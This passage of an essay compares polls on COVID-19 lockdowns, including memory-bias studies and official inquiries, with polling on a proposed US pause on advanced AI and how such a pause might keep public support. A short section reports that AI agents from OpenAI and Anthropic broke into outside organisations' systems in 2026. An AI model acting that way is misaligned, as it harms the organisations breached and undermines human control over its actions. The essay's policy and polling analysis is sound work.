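Closing nonessential businesses was the least popular of the American measures, with 34% calling it wrong. It also divided the parties most, as 73% of Democrats thought it right, compared with 29% of Republicans. In Britain, Eat Out to Help Out was the only one of nine policies that more people called wrong than right. The scheme encouraged people to mix by subsidising restaurant meals in August 2020. Half now call it wrong, although most supported it at the time.

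Americans came to view some restrictions more favorably between March 2024 and March 2025. The share who thought closing schools had been right rose from 51% to 60%, and the share who thought the same about closing nonessential businesses rose from 40% to 47%. The margin of error in 2025 was about 4 points, so the rise for schools is more certain than the rise for businesses.

Parents who think that schools stayed closed for too long may still believe that closing them in March 2020 was right. In the Pew survey, 55% of Republicans and 17% of Democrats said that schools in their area had stayed closed for too long. In Britain, 61% of people who had school-age children at the time endorsed the closures, only slightly fewer than in the public as a whole.

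PoliticsHome's *Public Likely To Comply With Lockdown Measures To Halt New Pandemic* (2025) reports a survey of 2,205 people in the United Kingdom by the polling company Savanta. In the survey, 64% were concerned about the lasting impact of lockdowns on children. Yet 42% said they would be more likely to support closing primary schools in a new pandemic than they had been in 2020, and 34% said they would be just as likely. Those two groups make up 76% of respondents, so at least 40% of respondents must have been both concerned about the impact on children and no less willing to close primary schools.

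Question wording can make opposition look larger than it is. *Supermajority of Voters Support Health and Medical Freedom, Poll Shows* (Manookian and Tucker, 2026) reports that 61.9% of 1,000 registered American voters agreed that COVID-19 lockdowns and restrictions "caused excessive damage to American society". Manookian and Tucker lead the two groups that commissioned the poll, both of which campaign against such measures. A person can believe that lockdowns did too much damage and still think that some restrictions were necessary, so the result does not establish majority opposition to the measures in retrospect, although Manookian and Tucker present it that way. People also tend to agree with statements that pollsters put to them, and this one offered no alternative. Despite that tendency, UnHerd, a website whose article on the British poll is critical of lockdowns, found that only 27%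 of Britons agreed that lockdowns had been a mistake in retrospect, while 54% disagreed.

### Whether people say they would comply again

In a Savanta poll, 38% of people said they would be more likely to comply with a full lockdown in a new pandemic than they were in 2020, 36% said they would comply to the same level and 22% said they would be less likely to comply. Half of Labour voters and 44% of Conservatives said they would be more likely to comply, compared with 25% of Reform voters. Only supporters of Reform and of Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, leaned towards complying less, and a survey of this size would have included very few Plaid Cymru voters.

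PoliticsHome adds the first two groups and reports that three quarters of the public are at least as willing as before. That is correct, but it includes people who ignored the rules in 2020 and would ignore them again. The survey also suggests that most people would support a lockdown lasting between 4 and 16 weeks, but that support drops considerably beyond that. This fits the German experiment of April 2020, in which people objected strongly to a lockdown of about ten months.

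Americans are somewhat less likely to favour repeating the measures than to say they were right. In YouGov's survey, 68% thought requiring masks indoors had been right, while 58% would favour requiring masks in another serious pandemic. Among Republicans, the figures were 46% and 33%. 60% thought remote schooling had been right and 55% would favour it again, up from 46% in August 2022. A ban on large indoor events had 55% support and compulsory vaccination had 43%. The gaps may partly reflect the questions, since people asked about a future pandemic have to imagine the disease.

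In the Pew survey, 80% of Democrats said that the pandemic had taken at least a minor toll on them, compared with 69% of Republicans, yet Democrats are much more favourable to restrictions. This is the opposite of what we would expect if hardship turned people against restrictions. The comparison is rough, because the toll includes illness and bereavement as well as the effects of the rules, and people's politics may affect how they describe their own losses.

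Pew also found that only 35% of Republicans rated public health officials' response as excellent or good, compared with 79% of Democrats. But 68% of Republicans and 72% of Democrats thought people in their own community would do a good job in a future health emergency. This confidence may help future cooperation, because people who expect their neighbours to cooperate have more reason to do so themselves, whatever they think of officials.

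None of these surveys can show that the experience changed anyone's willingness. To show that, researchers would need to have asked the same people before 2020 and again afterwards whether they would accept a lockdown. Savanta's question instead relies on people remembering how well they complied.

### How people misremember the pandemic

*Historical narratives about the COVID-19 pandemic are motivationally biased* (Sprengholz, Henkel and colleagues, 2023) tested such memories against answers people had given at the time. In the first study, 1,644 German adults had answered a survey in the summer of 2020 or the following winter. In late 2022, the researchers asked them the same questions again, about the risk of infection, trust, mask wearing and whether the measures were exaggerated. The researchers also asked participants to recall their earlier answers, and showed them a chart of past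 cases to help them remember.

The researchers then estimated how much each person's memory owed to the past and how much to the present. In simplified form, their model is:

recalled answer = s + t × earlier answer + n × present answer

Each answer is measured as its distance from the average earlier answer. With perfect memory, t would be 1 and both s and n would be 0. A positive s means people remember a higher level than they reported at the time. For the chance of infection, the main estimate of n was 0.74, while the estimate of t was 0.16 and not statistically different from zero. People's memories of their 2020 beliefs therefore mostly reflected what they believed in 2022.

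The direction of the error depended on vaccination. On a scale from 1 to 7, vaccinated people had rated their chance of infection at 3.68 on average, but they later recalled a rating of 4.30. The more strongly they identified with being vaccinated, the more they overestimated their earlier rating. Among unvaccinated people, stronger identification with being unvaccinated went with recalling a lower risk. People with larger errors in either direction also held more extreme views on whether the government's measures had been appropriate.

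These errors were hard to correct. In a second study, with 3,105 people in Germany and Austria, neither a lottery for €100 that favoured accurate answers nor information about other people's errors reliably improved recall. In a third study, with 906 vaccinated people in Germany, some participants could each win €25, with better odds the closer they came to their original answer. This only partly reduced the bias. Without the incentive, people overstated their past estimate of infection risk by about 1.6 points on the seven-point scale, and the incentive cut this by about 0.4.

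The recalled answers were wrong, and Sprengholz and colleagues think this is because people distort their memories to fit their present identity. They argue that money shouldn't help people who have simply forgotten, and it did not reliably help people remember what time of day they had answered the earlier survey. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because someone trying harder might well remember how frightened they had been, but hardly anyone could work out the time of day that way.

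The fourth study surveyed 5,121 people in ten countries (Britain, Germany, Italy, Spain, Sweden, the United States, Mexico, Australia, Japan and South Korea). It had no earlier answers from these people, so it compared their guesses about how the public had felt in the spring of 2020 with a survey from that time. In every country, most respondents overestimated how many people had thought infection likely, and in all but Japan and Mexico, most underestimated how many had thought the illness severe. These errors are about other people's views, and they may come from news coverage as much as from memory.

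Despite memory errors, a 2025 poll still measures what people think in 2025, which is probably a better guide to their response to the next emergency than what they thought in 2020. But it can't show what they thought in 2020, and it may exaggerate how divided they were then, because vaccinated and unvaccinated people misremember in opposite directions. If Savanta's respondents remember being more careful than they were, those who promise to comply "to the same level" are promising to do more than they did. Chris Hopkins of Savanta suggests that the 38% who would be more likely to comply may be tacitly admitting that they broke the rules last time.

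In the ten-country study, the share of people who intended to comply with the rules in a new pandemic ranged from 49% in Japan to 84% in Mexico, and was 64% in the United States. In *Learning from the past?*, a summary of the research, Sprengholz and colleagues write that the experience of COVID-19 may make people less likely to follow future rules. Their evidence is that in nine of the ten countries, people who judged past measures more harshly were less willing to comply again. This doesn't show that willingness fell, since the same people may already have been unwilling in 2020.

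Mexico had the largest share of people who strongly wanted to punish politicians for their handling of the pandemic (49%) and the largest share who intended to comply with precautions again. At least a third of the Mexican sample must have been in both groups.

### What official reviews expected

An inquiry commissioned by Australia's government to review its pandemic response reported in October 2024. The *COVID-19 Response Inquiry Summary Report* concludes that trust has eroded and that Australians would probably not accept many of the same measures again. According to The Star's *Fewer Australians will accept lockdowns in future pandemics, report says* (2024), the inquiry thought the public's early cooperation was unlikely to recur, and found that vaccine mandates had led fewer people to get vaccinated against COVID-19 and other diseases.

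Australia's COVID-19 Response Inquiry did not think the early restrictions had been a mistake. Crowley (2024), in *Review of Covid response finds Australians unlikely to accept lockdowns again*, reports that it praised leaders' "courageous decisions" and concluded that without them the death toll would have been several times larger. It thought the response got worse later, partly because governments communicated poorly. The inquiry itself says that federal and state leaders announced a joint effort to gather evidence for changing the isolation and quarantine rules as the country reopened, but that this never happened, which undermined public confidence. It argues that showing people the evidence for a measure reduces fear and distrust.

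The inquiry's forecast that Australians would refuse restrictions is a judgement based partly on what members of the public told it. In a 2024 survey that the inquiry cites, only a third of respondents thought the government had over-reacted. But the forecast may still be more accurate than the polls, because complying with a lockdown is much harder than promising to. British surveys during the pandemic found that far more people intended to isolate than actually did. Many Australians also lived through months-long lockdowns, the kind that respondents elsewhere liked least.

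The UK Covid-19 Inquiry criticised all four of the country's governments for failing to plan for a lockdown, and said they should have worked out from the start how to impose and lift strict restrictions. It concluded that the lockdowns saved lives but became inevitable only because of the governments' acts and omissions. The inquiry was criticising how governments came to need lockdowns, so a voter could accept all of its criticism and still comply next time.

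Trust can also fall sharply for reasons that have little to do with memories of lockdowns. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public interest fell from 87% in April 2020 to 73% in October 2023. SSRS's *Trust in CDC has fallen dramatically in the last year* (2026) reports a much faster fall in trust in the health recommendations of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main federal public health agency. That trust fell from 77% in spring 2025 to 50% a year later, after changes in the leadership of federal health agencies. The two questions differ, but after such a large fall, what Americans said in early 2025 about a future pandemic may already be a poor guide to how they would respond to the agency's advice now.

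## What this implies for public backing of an AI pause

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and majorities have backed a pause in several polls since 2023. But when respondents in one survey could choose mandatory safety standards instead, most did. The pandemic can help us judge how long support for a pause would last, though a pause would burden ordinary people much less than a lockdown did.

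### What Americans say about slowing AI

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, about a quarter thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. This is one of the better polls on the subject, because NORC recruits its panel by random sampling instead of letting people sign themselves up. In another poll that month, half of voters said AI was moving too fast (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*).

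Someone can think AI is moving too fast without wanting it to stop. In a CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, very few wanted to stop AI completely (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but most also expected AI to bring medical and scientific breakthroughs and thought the United States had to develop it faster than China.

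Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, announced a specific proposal for a pause on 3 September 2026. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently ban superintelligence, defined partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running and has set clear rules and procedures for reviewing models. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, adds that the United States would have to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

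According to *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026), the pause would cover systems trained with more than 10^25 calculations, and breaking the law could bring up to 20 years in prison. After the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections, the bill was still in committee in the House and the Senate.

Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the bill in September. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that 68% supported it and 25% opposed it. Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and 63% among Republicans. The question combined the temporary pause with the permanent ban, so we can't tell how many people would support the pause alone. The ban may account for some of the bill's popularity, since *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*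 (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of voters in another poll opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a six-month pause in 2023, surveyed 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025. The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. An advocacy group can commission an honest poll, but it chooses the questions, and wording strongly affects answers on this subject.

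All of these polls are American. A lasting pause would probably need other governments, especially China's, to agree, and American opinion can't show what people elsewhere would accept.

### When people can choose safety standards instead

In April 2023, shortly after the call for a six-month pause, YouGov found that 58 to 61% of Americans supported it, depending on the wording. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, then asked 2,444 adults a similar question with more neutral wording, and 51% supported a pause. This question briefly described the view of technology leaders who disagreed with the call, and referred to "some" leaders having signed it, where one of YouGov's versions had mentioned more than 1,000.

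The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that works on the risks of advanced AI, tested a much bigger change in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). It surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June 2026, using online panels that people choose to join. Respondents had to choose between pairs of policies. One policy was a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, which is effectively a pause. The table shows how support for a pause varied across the polls.

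| Date | What people were asked about | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Pause on some AI research, YouGov's three wordings | 58–61% | 19–23% |
| April 2023 | Much the same pause, more neutral wording | 51% | 25% |
| September–October 2025 | Immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe | 64% | – |
| June 2026 | Temporary ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| June 2026 | Temporary ban or mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |
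| September 2026 | The Sanders–Casar bill | 68% | 25% |

In the June 2026 rows, "against" means choosing the other policy. Support for the same ban fell from 63% to 21% when the alternative changed. Much of the support for a pause therefore seems to come from people who want some control over AI and would accept a pause if the only alternative were no control at all.

The comparison is somewhat biased against the ban. The standards option required companies to build in protections that would prevent AI from being used to make biological weapons or from escaping human control. A respondent who assumed these protections would work would see little reason to prefer a ban. Nobody knows whether standards could prevent these outcomes, and that doubt is a large part of the case for a pause.

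Although most people in the same survey rejected the temporary ban when they could choose standards instead, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it, which sounds like support for a conditional pause. The two questions differ in scope, because a system can be more powerful than today's without being smarter than humans. Agree-or-disagree statements also tend to inflate support.

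Together, the results suggest that most voters like standards best, a pause second and no regulation least. The Sanders–Casar bill fits this order fairly well, since it would pause development only until standards exist. But if its opponents in Congress offered standards without a pause, many of the bill's supporters would probably be satisfied.

### A few developers instead of whole populations

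A lockdown works only if millions of people follow it every day, whereas an AI pause would bind the few companies that can afford to train the largest models. The public would have to keep approving of the pause, or at least not vote to end it, but most people would not have to do anything else.

Americans' support for distancing held up much better in 2020 than their distancing did. This is encouraging for a pause, which would depend more on public support than on most people changing their behavior. A pause would also avoid the problem of people who approve of a rule but can't afford to follow it, such as workers without sick pay.

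Companies that want to keep training their models would still be tempted to break a pause, just as waiters who wanted to go to work were tempted to break lockdown rules. A government can inspect a handful of companies more easily than millions of homes, but one company's violation could matter far more than one dinner party during a lockdown.

A lockdown's costs fell on nearly everyone, while those of a pause would fall heavily on a few companies and their investors. These companies and investors have more reason to lobby against a pause than most voters have to lobby for one. *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (Axios, August 2026) described potential Democratic presidential candidates avoiding saying whether they backed a pause. If a 68% majority felt strongly about the issue, we would expect ambitious politicians to be less evasive.

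People who distrust politicians may still support a pause. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults on 9–13 October 2026, 49% trusted neither party to handle AI, and two-thirds thought the government was doing too little to regulate it (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). England's pandemic surveys showed a similar pattern, with much of the distrust coming from people who wanted stricter rules.

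### Costs that people would and wouldn't notice

A pause would mostly take away things people might have had later, rather than things they already had, such as the wages and evenings with friends they lost in lockdowns. Losing possible future benefits is easier to accept than a missing pay cheque, even when the loss is larger, because nobody can identify the people who would have benefited, such as the patients a delayed drug would have saved.

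Some people already feel these costs, though. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* reports that when Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause the day after the midterms, a person who claimed to have terminal lung cancer asked her to reconsider, because AI-powered research might save his life. Opponents of a pause could make such cases as vivid to the public as closed pubs were in 2020.

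Many people expect to lose more from AI than from a pause. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 79% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of U.S. jobs over the next ten years. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March telephone poll of 1,397 adults, 70% expected fewer job opportunities, up from 56% a year earlier. But only 30% of workers were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete.

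We can adapt the earlier rule for when a person complies to show why this matters. Suppose a voter backs a pause if p × L + a ≥ c, where p is how much she thinks the pause lowers the chance of a disaster, L is how bad the disaster would be for her, a is the weight she gives to other people, and c is what the pause costs her. If she thinks the pause will save her job, c is negative, say −5, and she backs the pause even if she sees no danger. If c later rises to 10, with L at 1,000 and a at 4 as before, she backs it only if she believes it lowers the risk by at least 0.6 percentage points.

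People who back a pause to save jobs might not keep supporting it, because a pause in developing new systems wouldn't stop employers from replacing workers with the systems they already have. If employers kept doing so, these supporters would be disappointed. Similarly, when Italians were asked about a long extension of their lockdown, those who had expected it to end sooner were more likely to say they would isolate less.

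Young people supported limits on contact less than others did during the pandemic, but they may be more willing than older people to back an AI pause. In Quinnipiac University's poll, Generation Z was the most pessimistic about jobs, with 81% expecting fewer opportunities. In the October poll by ABC News and its partners, 65% of adults under 30 said AI was bad for society, compared with 53% of those 40 and older. However, the AI Policy Institute found that concern was highest among people over 65, so it is too early to rely on young people's support.

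Other costs of a pause could appear quickly. Shares fell on the Thursday after the midterms, as investors worried that a Democratic Congress would slow the building of AI infrastructure. NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq dropped 5.5%, Nvidia 9.3% and the chipmaker AMD 17.3%. An election changes expectations about much more than AI, so the fall doesn't show how much a pause would cost. But if investors reacted the same way to a pause, people with retirement savings in shares would notice immediately.

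Depending on its wording, a pause law could also take away things people already have, not just delay future benefits. The Sanders–Casar proposal, as summarized, would ban both the development and deployment of superintelligence, which it defines to include systems that someone could "easily" modify to match human performance across many tasks. If officials read this broadly, it might cover tools that people already use. In a March Quinnipiac University poll, 51% of Americans said they had used AI to research topics they were curious about. Losing a tool they rely on would feel more like the closure of pubs than a delay to a new drug.

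Opposition to data centres, the buildings that house AI hardware, shows how strongly people respond to burdens they can see. Landes cites a count of about 45 local ballot measures on data centres in the midterms, including about 33 restrictive measures that passed. The main complaints were about utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. In Quinnipiac University's poll, 72% of people who opposed a data centre in their community gave electricity costs as a reason. Some of these voters might welcome a pause because it would slow construction, but their votes aren't evidence that they fear superintelligence.

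### Whether the break-ins produced a rally

In July 2026, OpenAI found that its AI agents had probably broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three other organisations during tests. These incidents were sudden and specific, like past events that produced rally effects, but the polls show no clear sign of one.

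Opinion had begun to turn against AI before the incidents. In Quinnipiac University polls, the share of Americans who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, and the share who thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI rose from 69% to 74%. The comparable figure for regulation was about two-thirds in October, after the break-ins, though it came from a different pollster.

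In June, 63% supported a pause over no regulation, and in September, 68% supported the bill. The questions and samples were too different for the five-point difference to show that support had changed. By September, people had also heard about the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who said the companies were "gambling with our lives", so it would be hard to separate the effect of the break-ins from that of later news.

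President Trump has opposed slowing AI and called warnings about it a "hoax". On 29 September he announced that the heads of several AI companies had signed an agreement to police themselves, but his approval on AI did not visibly rise. It was 31% in the Associated Press poll, which ended the day before the announcement, and 30% in the ABC News poll two weeks later.

This doesn't show how people would respond if a president ordered a pause. Support for leaders in Denmark and New Zealand jumped when they announced strict measures, whereas Trump announced a voluntary agreement. The US is also polarised, and in some polarised places leaders gained little or no support during the pandemic.

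If a future incident produces a rally in support for the government, it probably won't last. Opposition voters in New Zealand lost their extra satisfaction with the government after about two months. That might be long enough to pass a law, but the pause would then need support that didn't depend on the rally. New Zealanders' willingness to follow the rules outlasted the rally, which suggests that people can stop approving of a leader and still accept the precaution.

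### A disaster that doesn't happen

If a pause prevents a disaster, people will see nothing happen, as they would if there had never been any danger. Lockdowns had a milder version of this problem. Low infection numbers could make the virus look harmless, but people could also look at daily case counts, other countries and what happened when restrictions ended.

There is no daily count of AI disasters avoided, and most people's beliefs about the worst outcomes are rather abstract. In the October poll, 33% of Americans saw a high risk of human extinction from AI, while 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computer systems. Rethink Priorities found in 2023 that people's worry about AI was linked less closely to whether they expected it to cause extinction than to whether they expected its harms to outweigh its benefits. Concern about everyday harms may therefore sustain interest in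 a pause more than fear of extinction does.

A long pause could also make people less afraid of AI. Britons became less afraid of COVID-19 over two years, and vaccines gave them good reason to be. But a few uneventful years could reassure people about AI even if nobody had learned how to control it.

Smaller incidents would probably continue, because companies would still be running the systems they had already built. People might see those incidents as a reminder of why the pause exists, or as evidence that it isn't working. A government could reduce confusion about the pause's purpose by saying at the start which dangers it is meant to prevent. It could also publish safety test results for existing systems to help people judge the danger. Australia's pandemic inquiry recommended this kind of openness, but its advice was a judgement, not an experimental finding.

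### Rivals who carry on

When Dominic Cummings broke the British lockdown, he barely changed anyone else's chance of catching the virus. But if a rival country keeps building advanced AI during a pause, it is not only unfair to those who stopped but may also leave most of the danger in place.

Suppose the pause costs the voter in the invented example 10, and she believes it lowers the risk by 1 percentage point. The left side is then 1,000 × 0.01 + 4 = 14, so she supports the pause. If she learns that a rival is carrying on and decides that the pause lowers the risk by only 0.2 points, the left side falls to 6 and she opposes it, though she may be just as worried about AI as before.

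Americans' answers about competing with China on AI depend on how pollsters ask. Most people told CBS News that the United States must develop AI faster than China. But when a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters in December 2025 asked people to choose between careful development and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China, about eight in ten chose careful development. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* that slightly under half of people in the Associated Press poll thought competing with China should be a high priority in AI policy, while about eight in ten said the same of keeping AI under human control. Most people seem to want the United States to stay ahead of China, but not if that means sacrificing safety.

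*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that countries might agree to a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest. In an invented example, winning the race is worth 100 to a country, including the value of not falling behind, and losing control of AI would mean a loss of 2,000. If racing adds 2 percentage points to the chance of losing control, the expected loss is 40, so the country races. If it adds 10 points, the expected loss is 200, and the country is better off stopping even if its rival continues. The paper cites rising public concern as one sign that governments may come to think this way, though it acknowledges that concern doesn't necessarily change policy.

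### Party loyalty

Americans' party loyalties affected how they responded to the pandemic, and the gap between Republican and Democratic counties grew during its first months. Support for an AI pause is much less divided so far. In 2023 Rethink Priorities found no difference in support by political identity, and the parties differed by only 9 points on the Sanders–Casar bill. CBS News found that views of AI didn't closely follow partisanship.

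But there are signs this could change. In the Associated Press poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. The ABC News poll found that 80% of Republicans who identify with Trump's MAGA movement approved of his handling of AI, compared with 49% of other Republicans. Trump opposes a slowdown, while the best-known pause bill comes from two progressives, Sanders and Casar. If Republican voters hear for months that a pause is a left-wing project that helps China, many of the 63% who backed the bill in September could turn against it. This kind of partisan turn seems more likely to recur than the other ways Americans withdrew from pandemic precautions.

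### Whether the support would last

One view is that support for slowing AI is broad and lasting. Vox reported that in a 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, 72% of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up. Pollsters using different methods have kept finding majorities for caution since then, even as new AI systems have appeared and far more people have started using them. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, 64% supported a pause, even though the share of Americans who told Gallup that AI did more harm than good was lower that year (31%) than in 2023 (40%) or 2026 (39%).

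The other view is that this support is untested because people have not had to give anything up for it. Rethink Priorities warned that its respondents might be giving "pseudo-opinions", answers made up on the spot about a subject they had hardly considered. In the same poll, 72% said they worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. People probably have firmer opinions now. In December 2025, 63% of voters told Fox News that they were extremely or very worried about AI. But worrying about AI is much easier than accepting a fall in one's savings to slow it down.

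The AI Policy Institute attached counterarguments to many of its questions, which makes them harder to answer casually, but respondents who read a counterargument still give nothing up. Experiments that randomly vary a policy's details could come closer to measuring what people would sacrifice. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses this method to compare regulation aimed at safety with regulation aimed at innovation, and national with international rules. To test a pause, researchers could vary its length, the delay to new medicines, the effect on household income and whether China takes part, then measure how quickly approval falls as the sacrifice grows.

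Even that would measure only what people say. In Britain, people were much more likely to say they would isolate if they fell ill than to actually do it. The comparison is a little unfair, since backing a pause takes votes rather than daily effort. The pandemic also gives some reason for optimism, because support for most restrictions lasted through a year of real and heavy costs.

The evidence favours the first view for slower development and binding rules, which most Americans have supported for years across many question wordings. The second view is closer to the truth for a complete halt. A majority will accept a halt when they see no better way to control AI, but many of them would prefer something milder, and nobody knows how they would react to the costs.

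### Designing a pause to keep its support

Pandemic research offers some guidance on how to design a pause, though most of it is indirect.

| Design option | Pandemic evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| A stated end condition | Germans were more willing to comply with rules that followed infections than with fixed rules of the same length | Moderate, from imagined scenarios |
| Regular review dates | Italians were more likely to say they would isolate less if an extension was longer than they expected | Weak, because nobody tested review dates |
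| Compensation | Financial hardship went with unwillingness to be confined and, less clearly, with less isolation | Moderate for lockdowns, weak for a pause |
| Equal application | Confidence in the government fell suddenly after an official broke the rules, but compliance did not clearly follow | Strong for trust, weak for compliance |
| Support from all main parties | Trust rose in Denmark, where every party backed the lockdown, while Americans divided by party | Weak, because the countries differ in many ways |

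Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the pause would end once there is a working regulator with clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Everyone could see whether this had happened, but the condition concerns government rather than safety. Congress could end the pause by quickly setting up a weak regulator, or prolong it for years by delaying the regulator. The Future of Life Institute's condition, that advanced AI be proven safe, is closer to the purpose of a pause, but it would need an agreed test. Without one, the two sides would argue about whether the condition had been met, and the pause might begin to look permanent.

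Review dates could help as long as governments don't present them as likely end dates. A president who promised a six-month pause and then extended it twice would repeat the Italian government's mistake. It would be safer to say that the pause may last for years and that every six months officials will publish their reasons for continuing or ending it. The drawback is that people dislike long restrictions, as the German survey found, though a long pause might meet less resistance than a long lockdown because it wouldn't keep anyone at home.

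Compensation matters less for a pause because few people would lose their wages. Those most likely to lose them are construction workers on cancelled data centres and employees of AI companies. Money can't compensate a patient for a drug that arrives too late, so exempting specialised medical tools would be more useful, and the bill's threshold of 10^25 calculations might already exempt many of them. A payment to everyone would be another way to build support. According to Tom's Hardware, Sanders has separately proposed 50% public ownership of American AI companies and a $1,000 dividend for every American. Most Americans still think the pandemic payments were right, but that doesn't show whether the money made people more willing to accept the restrictions.

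Applying the rules equally probably matters more for a pause than it did for lockdowns. The Cummings affair damaged confidence much more clearly than compliance, and a pause depends on political approval. An exemption for a company close to the president, or for secret military projects, could do similar damage if it became public. The government would also need to punish violations promptly, since much of the anger at Cummings may have been about him keeping his job. Applying the rules equally across countries would be harder. A pause that takes effect only when other leading countries join would be fairer and more effective, but it might never begin.

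The risk that the public will tire of an AI pause is a weak reason to delay one. British officials delayed restrictions in 2020 partly because they thought people would tire of them, but nobody could predict when that would happen, and there is no reason to think anyone could do better with a pause. Waiting also risks starting the pause after the disaster it was meant to prevent. There may be other good reasons to pause later, for example if researchers could learn more from studying more advanced systems.
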